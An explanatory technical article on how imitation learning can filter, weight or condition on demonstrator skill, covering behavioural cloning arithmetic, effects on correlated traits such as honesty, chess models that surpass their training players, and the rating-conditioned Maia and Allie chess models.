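# Weighting and conditioning imitation learning on demonstrator skill

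## How imitation learning can use the skill of its demonstrators

Imitation learning trains a machine to do a task by having it copy recordings of people or programs, called demonstrators, doing that task. Engineers use it for robots, self-driving cars and game-playing programs. The first stage of training a language model has the same form, because the model learns to predict human text. According to *A Survey of Imitation Learning* (Zare, Kebria and colleagues, 2023), much of the method's appeal is that experts can often show a behaviour that they could not program.

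Demonstrators usually differ in skill. A public archive of chess games includes both beginners and masters, and a robotics laboratory may record both experienced operators and novices. A designer who has some measure of each demonstrator's skill can drop the weak demonstrators, give the strong ones more weight, or train the model with skill as an input and later set that input to a high level. Any of these methods can improve performance, but each can also change other features of the behaviour that correlate with the skill measure.

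### Behavioural cloning copies an average

The simplest kind of imitation learning is behavioural cloning. The designer collects pairs of a situation and the action that a demonstrator took in it, and trains a model by ordinary supervised learning to predict the action from the situation. The result is a policy, a rule that gives a probability for each action in each situation. Where the actions come from a fixed list, such as chess moves or words, the loss (the quantity that training makes as small as possible) is the average over all recorded pairs of

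−log p(action | situation)

where p is the probability that the model gave to the action the demonstrator took. The loss is large when the model thought that action unlikely. For continuous actions, such as the angle of a steering wheel, Han, Vanniasinghe and colleagues (2025), in *Ratatouille*, give the usual substitute, the squared distance between the model's action and the demonstrator's.

Neither loss has a term for who acted or how well things turned out. *Learning from the Best* (Kulkarni, Dhar and Cui, 2026) points out that standard behavioural cloning treats all demonstrations equally. With a mixed group of demonstrators, this produces an average. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) works out the ideal case, with unlimited data and a model flexible enough to fit anything. In that case, the loss is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the unweighted mean of the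 demonstrators' probabilities.

Suppose a chess position has one good move. Strong players find it 90 percent of the time and weak players 30 percent of the time, and 80 percent of the recorded games come from weak players. The clone plays the good move with probability 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.42. No player behaves like this, and the figure is much closer to the weak players' rate than to the strong players'. The clone's expected reward is also an average, so it cannot exceed that of the best demonstrator, as Zhang and colleagues prove. This assumes that the clone picks its moves at random according to the probabilities it has learned. A clone that always plays its most probable move can sometimes do better than everyone it copied, because it is in effect taking a majority vote. A clone trained with squared error averages the actions themselves. If half the drivers pass a post on the left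 and half on the right, the clone minimizes its loss by driving straight at the post.

The plain mean also assumes that all demonstrators meet the same situations equally often. When they do not, the clone's probabilities are a mean weighted by how often each demonstrator reaches the situation. If only weak players make the mistakes that lead to a position, for example, the clone has only weak players to copy there. *Advantage-Weighted Regression* (Peng, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) gives the formula for this weighted mean when data is pooled from several policies.

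Policies trained by imitation copy their demonstrators' manner, such as how fast they work, as well as their competence. In *The Relative Value of Demonstration Data*, Guo, Ren and colleagues (2026) trained policies on recordings of two experienced and two inexperienced operators steering a simulated robot arm to place a square nut on a rod. Policies trained on the inexperienced pair needed 1.55 times as many demonstrations to reach the same success rate within 25 seconds. Most of that gap arose because these policies took longer to succeed, and with a limit of 100 seconds the ratio fell to 1.11. When the arm needed only one grasp, the inexperienced operators took 1.74 times as long as the experienced ones to get from grasp to success, and the policies trained on them took 1.95 times as long as those trained on the experienced pair.

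### Four kinds of skill score

A designer who wants to treat demonstrators differently needs a skill score, meaning any number that gives evidence of competence. Competitive games have ratings such as Elo or Glicko-2, which estimate a player's strength from results against other players. If no results were recorded, an algorithm may be able to infer expertise from the demonstrations themselves. *Automatic weight learning for multiple data sources when learning from demonstration* (Argall, Browning and Veloso, 2009) describes an early example. Its method, tried on a simulated robot, learns a weight for each teacher from that teacher's observed reliability.

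Ratings and inferred expertise usually describe a person, whereas a return describes one attempt. It is the total reward collected from start to finish, so a strong player's bad attempt gets a low return. For language models, the score usually comes from a reward model, which is trained to predict how highly people would judge an answer. The score can be wrong because the model mispredicts people's judgment or because people misjudge the answer's quality.

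All of these are proxies, and a proxy can be checked against human judgement. In *What Matters in Quality-Aware VLA Pretraining*, Yan, Gong and colleagues (2026) scored robot demonstrations by how steadily they progressed towards the goal, then asked three people to mark the unproductive stretches in 50 of them. The rank correlation between the scores and the human judgements was 0.53 or 0.61, depending on the definition of progress, which makes the score a useful but loose guide. The researchers add that such a score may undervalue careful preparation or recovery from a mistake, since neither brings the goal much closer at the time.

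### Filtering, weighting and conditioning

Filtering and weighting both put a number w in front of each term of the loss, so that training minimises the average of

−w · log p(action | situation)

Plain behavioural cloning is the case in which w is 1 everywhere. Filtering uses only two values:

w = 1 if the skill score is at or above a threshold, and w = 0 otherwise

*Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) gives the textbook version of filtering, in which the designer ranks the recorded attempts by return and trains on the top k percent. Rejection fine-tuning does the same with answers that a language model has produced itself. Filtering out the weak players in the chess position above raises the clone's probability of playing the good move from 0.42 to 0.9. Kulkarni and colleagues filtered robot demonstrations by a score for smoothness of movement, and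 on one set of simulated tasks they got 16 percent higher success with a sixth of the data. But filtering also loses everything the discarded demonstrations contained. A chess model trained only on masters, for example, has few examples of how to play on from the bad positions that masters avoid.

Weighting keeps all the demonstrations and lets w vary smoothly. A common choice is the one Peng and colleagues use:

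w = exp(advantage / β)

The advantage of an action is how much better it is expected to turn out than the policy's average action in the same situation. The designer chooses β, which sets how sharply the weights favour good actions. When β is very large, all the weights are close to 1 and the method is nearly plain cloning. When β is small, a few excellent actions dominate. With β = 1, an action with an advantage of 1 counts 2.7 times as much as an average action; with β = 0.2, it counts 148 times as much. Weights that large can destabilise training, so Peng and colleagues cap them. *Simple Ingredients for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) instead proposes leaving the loss alone and drawing each example with a frequency proportional to its weight, which gives the same target. In the chess position, counting each strong player's game four times would balance the two groups and give the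 good move a probability of 0.6.

Conditioning leaves the weights at 1 and gives the model the skill score as an extra input. The model then learns p(action | situation, score), and in use somebody sets the score to the value they want. Bayes' rule shows what the model should learn:

p(action | situation, score) ∝ p(action | situation) · p(score | situation, action)

The first factor is the probability that the plain clone gives the action. The second is the probability of that score given that the demonstrator took the action. In the chess position, 42 percent of players choose the good move, and 43 percent of those who choose it are strong. Among the 58 percent who play something else, only 3.4 percent are strong. Multiplying the factors gives 0.18 for the good move and 0.02 for all other moves combined, so a model conditioned on strong play chooses the good move nine times in ten. Brandfonbrener,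 Bietti and colleagues (2022) derive this formula for returns in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* The return is the score that the Decision Transformer, a sequence model conditioned on a high return, takes as its input.

For strong play, then, an ideal conditioned model and an ideal filtered model agree, but the conditioned model can also imitate weak players, whose games the filtered model was not trained on. When the input is set to "weak", the conditioned model plays the good move 30 percent of the time, just as weak players do. Brandfonbrener and colleagues note that, with suitable data, an ideal return-conditioned policy can reproduce behaviour of any value. Conditioning is therefore attractive to someone who wants a practice opponent or a simulation of ordinary people. However, the model also retains any flaws in the low-scoring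 demonstrations, and whoever controls the input can make the model reproduce them.

Which method works best seems to depend on the details of the model and its training. Yan and colleagues compared all three on the same 5,000 human demonstrations with three robot models, each of which takes camera images and a written instruction. Filtering kept the better half of the data. Conditioning kept all of it and added a quality tag from 1 to 5 to each instruction. The researchers then fine-tuned and tested every model on 24 target tasks, asking the conditioned models for quality 5. With one definition of progress and one tag per demonstration, conditioning raised success from 57.4 to 58.0 percent for one model, from 5.1 to 8.8 percent for another, and from 25.8 to about 27.8 percent for the third. But on the third model, filtering beat conditioning in every matched comparison. When the team repeated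 the training with different random seeds, conditioning beat plain cloning in six runs out of nine and tied in one. When the fine-tuning had left the tags out, asking for quality 5 lowered one model's success by 2.4 points.

### What else moves when skill counts for more

Designers choose weights to raise performance, but these weights also affect every other feature of the demonstrations. A short algebraic calculation gives the size of the effect.

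Call any measurable property of behaviour other than skill a trait, such as how often a demonstrator gambles or lies, and write h for its value in a given demonstration. Let E stand for the average over all demonstrations. After weighting, the average of the trait is

E[w·h] / E[w]

The covariance of w and h measures whether they rise and fall together. By definition it is

Cov(w,h) = E[w·h] − E[w]·E[h]

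Rearranging the definition gives E[w·h] = E[w]·E[h] + Cov(w,h), and dividing by E[w] gives

weighted average of h = E[h] + Cov(w,h) / E[w]

Weighting changes the average of a trait by the trait's covariance with the weights, divided by the average weight. Evolutionary biologists use the same covariance to describe how selection changes a population, with reproductive success in place of the weights.

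For example, a designer might train a sales assistant on recorded conversations from four salespeople, weighting each salesperson by number of sales. The four made 2, 4, 6 and 8 sales, and 0, 10, 10 and 20 percent of their claims, respectively, were false.

| Seller | Sales (w) | False claims, % (h) | w − 5 | h − 10 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0 | −3 | −10 | 30 |
| B | 4 | 10 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
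| C | 6 | 10 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 8 | 20 | 3 | 10 | 30 |

Average sales are 5 and the average share of false claims is 10 percent. The covariance is the mean of the last column, which is 15. The shift is 15 / 5 = 3 percentage points, so the share of false claims in the weighted data is 13 percent. The designer wanted only more sales, but in this group higher sales tend to go with a higher share of false claims.

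Selecting more strongly for sales increases the share of false claims further. Keeping only the two best sellers raises it to 15 percent. Exponential weights, with each seller's sales minus the average as the advantage, give about 12 percent with β = 8 and about 16 percent with β = 2. The identity also covers conditioning, because Bayes' rule weights the probability of each action by a factor that depends on the score. An ideal model conditioned on sales of 8 makes false claims at seller D's rate of 20 percent, and it makes none when conditioned on sales of 2.

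Weighting does not have to make the trait worse. If the share of false claims instead fell from 20 percent for the weakest seller to 0 for the strongest, weighting by sales would lower the average from 10 to 7 percent. If sales and false claims had no covariance, the average would not change. The direction of the change depends on the demonstrators and the score, so one has to measure it.

Skill itself can take the place of h. Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, proves that when only successful attempts are imitated, the relative improvement in each situation equals the variance of the available actions' success rates divided by the square of their mean. This is the covariance identity with w and h both set to the success rate. The improvement is very small when the recorded choices barely differ in quality. In Russo's example, two options succeed 49.5 and 50.5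 percent of the time and are tried equally often. The variance is 0.000025 and the mean is 0.5, so imitating the successes raises the success rate from 0.5 to only 0.50005.

Some weights are accidental. Guo and colleagues used a training set in which half the demonstrations came from inexperienced operators. Their software sampled short segments of the recordings at random, which gave longer, slower demonstrations more weight, and the inexperienced operators' demonstrations supplied 66 percent of the training material.

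The identity describes the weighted data, but a model trained on that data may generalise differently. In tests by Guo and colleagues with 100 demonstrations and a limit of 100 seconds, clones of the experienced operators succeeded 57 percent of the time, clones of the inexperienced ones 52 percent, and clones of an equal mixture only 47 percent. Correcting the accidental weights did not solve this, since in a separate test at 25 seconds the mixture still needed about 14 percent more demonstrations than the separate values of its two halves predict. For a trait such as honesty, then, the covariance gives a reasonable first guess about the model, but only testing the model can confirm it.

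### Values, risk and honesty

Favoring demonstrators with high scores on any skill measure may also favor certain values, meaning what the demonstrators were trying to achieve and what they would give up for it. A score measures success at only one thing. Yan and colleagues observe that their progress labels do not explicitly encode safety, so an operator who hurries past a hazard can outscore one who slows down. Whether favoring high scorers also favors hurried operators depends on how scores and hurrying covary in the dataset.

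A score based on outcomes can reflect luck rather than skill. Russo simulates a choice among 100 options, of which 99 pay 0.5 on average with highly variable results and one reliably pays about 0.9. Imitating only the attempts that paid more than some threshold works well when the threshold is moderately high, because the reliable option usually clears it. As the threshold rises further, a growing share of the attempts that clear it come from the volatile options. The imitator increasingly chooses those options, and its average payoff eventually falls below that of choosing at random.

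The effect on honesty matters most where the score depends on what other people believe, as it does for the four sellers. False claims raise sales when customers cannot check them, but can lower sales when customers do check and take their business elsewhere after catching a lie.

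## Training only on strong players, or only on weak ones

Two of the best-known game-playing programs were first trained on human games filtered by rating. AlphaGo, built by Google DeepMind, was the first program to beat a professional at full-sized Go, and its first component was a behavioural clone of strong amateurs. In *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) used 29.4 million positions from 160,000 games on the KGS Go server, played by people ranked 6 to 9 dan, the top of the server's scale. The trained network predicted the human's move in 57 percent of unseen positions, compared with 44.4 percent for the best earlier system.

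The clone was still much weaker than the people it copied. Choosing moves without look-ahead, it won 55 percent of its games against Pachi, a program that had reached 2 dan on KGS, but only 8 percent against Crazy Stone, which had reached 6 dan. The team then trained a copy of the network by reinforcement learning, playing it against earlier versions of itself and adjusting it towards moves that won. This copy beat the original in more than 80 percent of games. But AlphaGo played better when the original clone proposed moves for its search than when the stronger copy did. Silver and colleagues suggest that this is because humans choose a varied set of promising moves, whereas reinforcement learning concentrates on a single best one.

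DeepMind used two skill cut-offs to train AlphaStar, its program for the strategy game StarCraft II. In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues first trained it on 971,000 recorded games by players with a matchmaking rating above 3,500, the top 22 percent. They then fine-tuned it, or continued its training, on 16,000 games won by players rated above 6,200. In one match-up, fine-tuning raised the win rate against a built-in opponent from 87 to 96 percent. Against people online, the fine-tuned agents averaged a rating of 3,699, which was above 84 percent of players but about 2,500 points below the weakest players in the fine-tuning set.

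*AlphaStar Unplugged* (Mathieu, Ozair and colleagues, 2023) tested training on only the top players from the start, with a newer agent and a larger set of games. Each game gave two recordings, one per player. Trained on all 2.8 million recordings above the 3,500 cut-off, the agent beat a built-in opponent 84 percent of the time. Training on only the 65,000 recordings of players above 6,000 lowered the win rate to 65 percent, and using only those players' wins lowered it to 51 percent. The best method was again to train on everything and then fine-tune on wins above 6,200, which gave a win rate of 89 percent.

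The researchers attribute the drop to having less data. Keeping only wins halves the data again and probably improves its quality little, since the matchmaking system pairs players of similar rating and the loser of a top game is nearly as good as the winner. Each result comes from a single training run, but the differences are large. All the agents also received the player's rating as an input, which the team set to the maximum during play, so fine-tuning on strong players helped even a model that was already conditioned on skill. Advantage-weighted regression, Peng and colleagues' weighting method, did no better here than plain cloning.

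Later Go programs moved away from human games. Andy Okun, reporting from a 2017 summit in Wuzhen, wrote that AlphaGo Master learned from games its predecessors had played against themselves. *Learning to Play* (2026) recounts how its successor, AlphaZero, learned Go, chess and shogi from scratch by self-play. In StarCraft, however, random exploration is very unlikely to find a long, coordinated strategy, so AlphaStar's reinforcement learning started from a policy trained to imitate humans and penalised the agent for straying from it. In a simplified test by Vinyals and colleagues, the agent reached an Elo rating of 1,540 with all its uses of human data and 149 with none.

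### A model that outplays its teachers

Zhang and colleagues did the opposite and removed the strong players. They took about a billion games that people played on the free chess server Lichess between January and October 2023, and trained models only on games by players rated up to 1000, 1300 or 1500. Each model was a transformer, the kind of network behind modern language models, with 50 million parameters. They called it ChessFormer, but it is unrelated to the chess architecture that Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) introduced two years later in *Chessformer*.

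ChessFormer treats chess as text, predicting the next character in the written record of a game. It isn't given the board, the rules or the players' ratings. To measure its strength, the researchers had each model play 100 games against each of three levels of the chess engine Stockfish, and counted a game as lost if the model failed to produce a legal move in five attempts. They had estimated the Lichess ratings of those Stockfish levels by matching them against Maia bots, which imitate human players. According to Lichess' *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine*, Maia bots play above the level they were trained on because they act like a committee.

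The results depended on temperature. At temperature 1, a model samples from the probabilities it has learned, while at 0.001 it almost always takes the most probable option. At 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. This put the first model about 500 points above the best player in its data, a gap at which the stronger side would expect to score about 95 percent. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass the best player in its data.

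### Averages and votes

At temperature 1, no such gain is possible under the assumptions of the proof. An ideal clone averages its demonstrators' probabilities, so with k experts, each equally likely to have supplied the move in any position, its expected reward is the average of theirs:

R(clone) = [R(expert 1) + … + R(expert k)] / k ≤ R(best expert)

The clone equals the best expert only if all the experts are equally good.

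Lowering the temperature breaks the link to the average. In its usual form, temperature τ changes each probability p(a) to

p(a)^(1/τ) / Σ p(b)^(1/τ)

where the sum runs over all available moves b. (The proof uses a slightly different formula with the same limit.) As τ approaches 0, the move with the highest average probability takes everything. This amounts to a vote in which every expert divides one ballot among the moves according to how often they would play each. Zhang and colleagues prove that the clone beats the best expert at every sufficiently low temperature exactly when the winner of this vote does. The reasoning is short: as τ falls, the clone's reward approaches the reward of the winning moves, so if that limit lies above the best expert, the clone must eventually pass the expert too.

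Suppose three players face the same position, and each plays the good move 40 percent of the time and otherwise makes one particular mistake. If each player makes a different mistake, averaging their move probabilities gives 0.4 for the good move and 0.2 for each mistake. If they all make the same mistake, the good move still gets 0.4, but the mistake gets 0.6.

| Temperature | Good move, different mistakes | Good move, same mistake |
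|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 57% | 31% |
| 0.25 | 84% | 16% |
| 0.001 | 100% | 0% |

The players are equally skilled in both columns, but the vote makes the clone perfect when they make different mistakes and hopeless when they make the same ones.

A vote can correct even a single bad player's errors, provided they are random. If a player chooses the best of 20 legal moves one time in ten and otherwise picks at random, the best move has a probability of 0.145 and every other move 0.045, so a clone that takes the most probable move plays perfectly. A vote can also combine the strengths of different specialists. If five players are each perfect in a different fifth of all positions and random elsewhere, their average gives the right move a probability of 0.24 and each of the other 19 moves 0.04. The vote is therefore always right, although each player is right only 24 percent of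 the time if the five kinds of position are equally common.

A chess model departs from this ideal in two ways. Most positions after about move 15 are unique, so the model can't rely on a tally of recorded moves and has to generalise from similar positions. It also writes moves one character at a time. If three knight moves have probability 0.2 each and a bishop move has 0.4, the model can choose a knight move, because "N" is the likelier first letter.

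The pattern of improvement nevertheless fits the explanation. The researchers took 100 games that the weakest-trained model had played at temperature 0.001 and compared each move with 100 alternatives sampled at temperature 1. By Stockfish's estimate, the low-temperature moves raised the chance of winning by 2.15 percentage points on average, from 37.8 to about 40 percent. The gain was relatively large in a few positions, and more than 5 points in some of them, as one would expect if weak players mostly choose reasonable moves but occasionally blunder, each in their own way. The low-temperature moves also matched Stockfish's top move more often, 29.6 percent of the time instead of 22.6 percent.

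### Does the vote need a varied electorate?

To explain why the 1500 model failed, Zhang and colleagues propose that a player rated 1000 resembles a 1500 player with random errors added, but that a 1500 player differs from a 2000 player by more than random errors. On this view, most of the mistakes that remain at 1500 are ones that players share.

To test this, they measured how varied the recorded moves were. They sampled a million games from each dataset, kept the positions with more than 100 recorded moves, and calculated the entropy of the moves chosen in each. Entropy is highest when players choose evenly among the legal moves and zero when they all choose the same one. Entropy was highest in the dataset capped at 1000, lower at 1300 and lowest at 1500, as the explanation predicts.

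This is fairly weak evidence. It rests on three datasets, and the positions that occur often enough to measure come mostly from openings and endgames. Entropy also measures how much players differ, not whether their errors are independent. Another possible explanation is that a model of this size, playing without being shown the board, may be unable to get much beyond a rating of 1500 however good its data. The first two models would then surpass the players they learned from, and the third would not. Training larger models on the same games would help show which explanation is right. In a separate simulation with five artificial experts, where the researchers controlled the noise directly, the imitator surpassed the best expert when diversity was high and temperature was low.

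In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) followed up with simulated experts whose errors they could control. Each expert knew a fixed share of a network of invented facts and held false beliefs about the rest. They fine-tuned the language model GPT-2 on paragraphs expressing these experts' beliefs. With 100 experts who each knew as little as 20 percent of the facts, the model answered more than 80 percent of questions correctly when it always gave its most probable answer. When it sampled answers at temperature 1, its accuracy stayed close to that of a single expert. If 20 of 100 experts give the correct answer and the other 80 are spread over many wrong ones, the correct answer is usually still the most common.

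The simulation made the errors independent by design. Abreu and colleagues point out that real nonexperts often share misconceptions, in which case a majority vote may fail. They found that a model can also outperform the people it learns from when those people write mostly about what they know, and that this can work even when misconceptions are shared. Lawyers, for instance, comment on law more than other people do, so the training text on law comes disproportionately from people who understand it. In the simulation, experts who each knew only 1 or 10 percent of the facts could together teach a model almost all of them, as long as there were enough experts and they kept largely to their own subjects. Without the assumption that every expert is equally likely to speak on every question, a clone can beat the best expert even at temperature 1.

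A third route is to combine knowledge held by different experts. A larger model answered 34 percent of questions that required joining facts from two experts, compared with 20 percent for a simple guessing strategy. When it wrote out the intermediate step, it answered over 60 percent. Voting alone could not have produced these answers, because no expert in the data knew them. Zhang and colleagues similarly argue that removing errors in chess is not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond any human expert.

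Other results support the idea that removing noise from demonstrations helps. When Mathieu and colleagues lowered their StarCraft clone's temperature from 1 to 0.8, its win rate rose from 84 to 88 percent, and the fine-tuned version's rose from 90 to 95 percent. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (2026) considers a noisy expert who can still comment on what the learner does. In tests on school mathematics problems with a teacher model made noisy by a high temperature, learning from its comments worked much better than copying a fixed set of its answers.

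### What a vote does to traits

The chess experiment measured only playing strength, so applying the argument to values, risk and honesty is an inference it did not test. But the arithmetic of the vote applies to any choice on which demonstrators differ, whether or not one option is better.

At very low temperature, a clone always makes the choice that most players would make. If 60 percent of players would decline a certain gamble and 40 percent would take it, the clone always declines. A mild tendency in the group becomes a fixed habit in the model, and the minority's attitude disappears from its behaviour. The same would happen to a moral view held by a third of writers if the other two thirds agreed on a different one. This removes unusual mistakes, but it also removes an unusual view when it is the only correct one.

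Weighting by skill makes a trait more common if it goes with a high score, whereas a majority vote ignores scores and makes a trait more common if most demonstrators already show it in the situation at hand. Filtering by skill still matters because it determines who votes. Weak players may share misconceptions that strong players have outgrown, and strong players may share a professional habit, such as a willingness to take certain risks, that a more mixed group would have outvoted.

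The demonstrators' average rate of lying is a poor guide to how honest a low-temperature clone will be. Suppose, as with the four salespeople, that 10 percent of all claims are false. If the lies are scattered, so that most sellers tell the truth on every question, the clone makes no false claims. If all the sellers tell the same lie on one question in ten and are otherwise truthful, the clone also lies 10 percent of the time. If the sellers lie 60 percent of the time on one yes-or-no question in six, and never on the others, the clone always lies on that question, and its overall rate rises to 17 percent.

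## Maia: chess models that take a player's rating as input

Lichess records both players' ratings for every rated game, so a designer can give a model the rating along with the board and later set the rating to any value. The best-known attempts at this are the Maia chess models. They are designed to make the move a person of a given rating would make, including mistakes, rather than the strongest move, so that they can serve as practice partners or tutors.

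People usually get human-level play from a chess engine by weakening it. In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, McIlroy-Young, Kleinberg and colleagues (2020) tested whether this also makes the engine play like a human. They ran versions of Stockfish that searched to different depths on positions from Lichess games. The versions chose the same move as the human player 33 to 41 percent of the time, and the deepest-searching ones best predicted the moves of almost all players, including weak ones. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source recreation of AlphaZero, reached 46 percent at most, and each version of it predicted players of every rating about equally well. So weakening an engine makes it lose more often but doesn't make it err like a human. *Opening Rankings from Engine Self-Play Are Less Certain Than They Look* (2026) distinguishes human error from the effect of Stockfish's reduced-strength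 setting, which adds a random bias that can favour a weaker move.

McIlroy-Young and colleagues built the first Maia by training Leela-style networks to predict human moves. They trained nine networks, one for each 100-point rating band from 1100 to 1900, each on 12 million games in which both players belonged to the band. This filters the data by both a lower and an upper rating limit. The best network predicted about 53 percent of moves, and each network did best on players in its own band or slightly above it. The worst pairing, the 1900 network predicting players rated 1100, scored 46 percent, which matched the highest accuracy any engine reached at any rating level.

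Because the nine networks were trained separately, they might predict that players rated 1300 find a move, players rated 1400 miss it and players rated 1500 find it again. In *Maia-2*, Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2024) measured how often the predicted probability of the correct move rose steadily with rating. This happened in only about 1 percent of positions for the nine networks and in 27 percent for Maia-2, a single network conditioned on rating.

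Maia-2 sorts ratings into 11 bands and learns a vector, or list of numbers, for each. The first part of the network processes the board without access to the ratings. The ratings enter in the next part, through what Tang and colleagues call skill-aware attention. Attention is the step in a transformer at which each part of the input draws information from the other parts, and a vector called a query determines which parts it draws on. Maia-2 adds a term for the two players' ratings to every query:

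query = (query from the board) + (own rating vector, opponent's rating vector) · W

where W is a matrix of learned numbers. The rating therefore changes which features of the position affect the choice of move. Changing the rating of the player to move altered the predicted move in up to 22 percent of positions. Changing the opponent's rating altered it in up to 6 percent.

### A rating as a mix of two vectors

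Rating bands put players rated 1199 and 1201 in different groups. Allie, described in *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (Zhang, Jacob and colleagues, 2024), replaces the bands with a vector for each player's rating. It processes a game as a sequence of moves, much as a language model processes words, and the two rating vectors come at the start of the sequence. Each is a weighted average of two learned vectors, one for a rating of 500 and one for 3000. Players with similar ratings therefore get similar vectors, so the model can learn about a rating from games played at nearby ratings.

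Maia-3 is the version of Monroe and colleagues' Chessformer that predicts human moves, and it uses the same device on a wider scale. The input for a rating k is

e(k) = γ · e(weak) + (1 − γ) · e(strong), with γ = (5000 − k) / 5000

The vector e(weak) corresponds to a rating of 0, and e(strong) to a rating of 5000, which Monroe and colleagues call "engine-level". Each consists of 128 numbers that the model learns in training. A player rated 1000 is represented by a mix of 80 percent e(weak) and 20 percent e(strong). The share of e(strong) rises to 50 percent for a player rated 2500 and 60 percent for a player rated 3000, which is about as high as human ratings go. The network receives one mix for the player to move and one for the opponent, both attached to its description of each of the 64 squares.

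All these mixes lie on a straight line, so they hold no more information than the rating itself. Monroe and colleagues point out that a single number would have worked as well, but that vectors can also serve other uses, such as modelling an individual's style. Tang and colleagues had preferred rating bands because chess behaviour does not change in proportion to rating. In Maia-3, the rest of the network can learn this nonlinear relationship from the linear input.

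The standard measure of success is move-matching accuracy, the share of positions in which the model's most probable move is the one the human played. Zhang, Jacob and colleagues compiled a test set of 884,049 positions from Lichess blitz games, in which each player usually has three to five minutes. They left out the first five moves of each game, which players often know by heart, and moves made with under 30 seconds on the clock.

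| Model | Parameters | Human moves matched |
|---|---|---|
| Maia-3 | 79 million | 57.1% |
| Allie with search | 355 million | 55.9% |
| Allie without search | 355 million | 55.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | 175 billion | 53.7% |
| Maia-2 | 23 million | 52.0% |
| Maia (nearest of the nine networks) | 92 million in all | 51.6% |

The comparison is a little unfair to Maia-2, which was trained on slower games and takes only the current position as input. Maia-3 also takes the seven previous positions, which raised accuracy from 54.0 to 55.4 percent in a small version of the model. GPT-3.5, a general language model from OpenAI, also beats Maia-2, perhaps because it is given the whole game. No model could get near 100 percent, because the same player does not always make the same move in the same position.

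### Predicting people and beating them

Move-matching accuracy is a poor measure of playing strength. Stockfish would beat any human but matches about two in five human moves, while a model that predicted beginners' moves perfectly would play like a beginner.

Even a model that imitates strong players can play well below the rating it is given as input. Zhang, Jacob and colleagues had several versions of Allie play 7,483 blitz games against 2,412 people on Lichess. The basic version, which picks moves at random according to its learned probabilities, received its opponent's rating as its own. It performed at 1134 against players rated about 1100, but at only 2136 against players rated about 2500. A second version, which had its rating fixed at 2500 and always took the most probable move, performed at only 2260 against the stronger group.

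The team closed the gap by adding search, which let Allie explore possible continuations before moving. It explored more in positions where it predicted that a human would think for longer. With about 50 continuations per move on average, its performance against players rated 2500 rose from 2136 to 2528. Its move-matching accuracy rose from 55.7 to 55.9 percent.

A gap of nearly 400 rating points can correspond to a difference of only 0.2 percentage points in accuracy because accuracy gives every position the same weight, and in most positions the move is either obvious or not very important. Yet one mistake can decide a game. If one model blunders in an additional 1 percent of positions compared with another, it has a 33 percent chance of making at least one extra blunder over a game of 40 moves. People who played Allie often complained of its late blunders.

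Monroe and colleagues argue that strong players should be harder to imitate because their play rests on more sophisticated reasoning. Weak play is simpler but inconsistent, so accuracy levels off at around 50 percent however good the model is. Strong play is more consistent, so a better model can predict it more accurately. Maia-3's largest gains over earlier models without search, up to 5 percentage points, came with very strong players. The effects of adding search are consistent with this argument. Search made the first Maia 5 to 10 percentage points worse at predicting players rated between 1100 and 1900, but it made Allie better at predicting players rated 2300 and above, who presumably do more searching themselves.

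A high skill input therefore can't produce play that the network is unable to compute. Bayes' rule gives the right probabilities for an ideal model, but Allie without search is some way from ideal at the highest ratings.

### Weak play from a network that encodes more

When Maia-2 receives a low rating and blunders, its internal state may no longer contain the facts about the board needed to find a better move, because the low rating removed them. Alternatively, the facts may still be there and the network picks the weak move anyway. Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) ran experiments in *Playing Dumb* to find out which explanation is correct.

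To select positions, they first ran Maia-2 on Lichess positions at all 11 rating settings, always giving both players the same rating. They kept positions where the model chose an inferior move at low settings and the engine's best move from some higher setting upwards. They then narrowed these to positions where the lowest setting produced a blunder, defined as a move that cuts the chance of winning by more than 10 percentage points. That left 1.15 million positions in which raising only the rating input changes the model's move from a blunder to the best move.

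Next they tested whether the network encodes 172 chess concepts that a computer can check directly from the board, such as whether a knight is attacking two more valuable pieces, or whether a piece has more attackers than defenders. For each concept and rating setting, they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts from the network's internal numbers whether the concept is present. Half the positions contained the concept, so guessing would have scored 50 percent. The probes averaged about 96 percent, and the average hardly changed from the lowest rating to the highest. Probes trained at the highest setting still scored about 93 percent when tested at the lowest.

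This may be because the first part of Maia-2 processes the board before the rating enters, so a low rating would have to erase simple information about attackers and defenders that the network has already computed. The rating may matter more for concepts that require more judgement. When Tang and colleagues probed Maia-2 for Stockfish's overall evaluation of a position, accuracy did increase with the rating input. None of the 172 concepts requires looking several moves ahead.

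A probe can also detect information that has no influence on the moves, so Jiao and colleagues tested whether the internal states at low ratings could support better moves. They froze the whole network except its output layer, which converts 1,024 internal numbers into a score for each move and holds 8.2 percent of the parameters. For each of the 71 concepts with enough suitable positions, they retrained a copy of this layer to choose the best move at every rating setting. On new positions, the share of best moves rose from 14.4 to 82.8 percent in the lowest band (ratings below 1200) and from 89.4 to 91.2 percent in the highest band they report (1800 to 1999).

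Retraining could have added this ability rather than uncovered it, and two further results bear on that concern. When the researchers retrained the output layer only on internal states from the highest rating setting, it still found the best move 80.0 percent of the time in the lowest band. A layer retrained for one concept also did worse than the original on other concepts in every band but the lowest, so retraining had not simply produced a stronger all-round player. The researchers also amplified the internal features associated with a concept, without retraining any part of Maia-2. This raised the rate of best moves in the lowest band to 42.7 percent, compared with 16.3 percent when they amplified features at random.

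Weak play can therefore understate what a model encodes. Someone who tested Maia-2 only at a low rating would underestimate the information inside it and not realize how small a change would produce better moves. The size of the effect is specific to these positions, though, because Jiao and colleagues chose ones that Maia-2 solves when given a higher rating.

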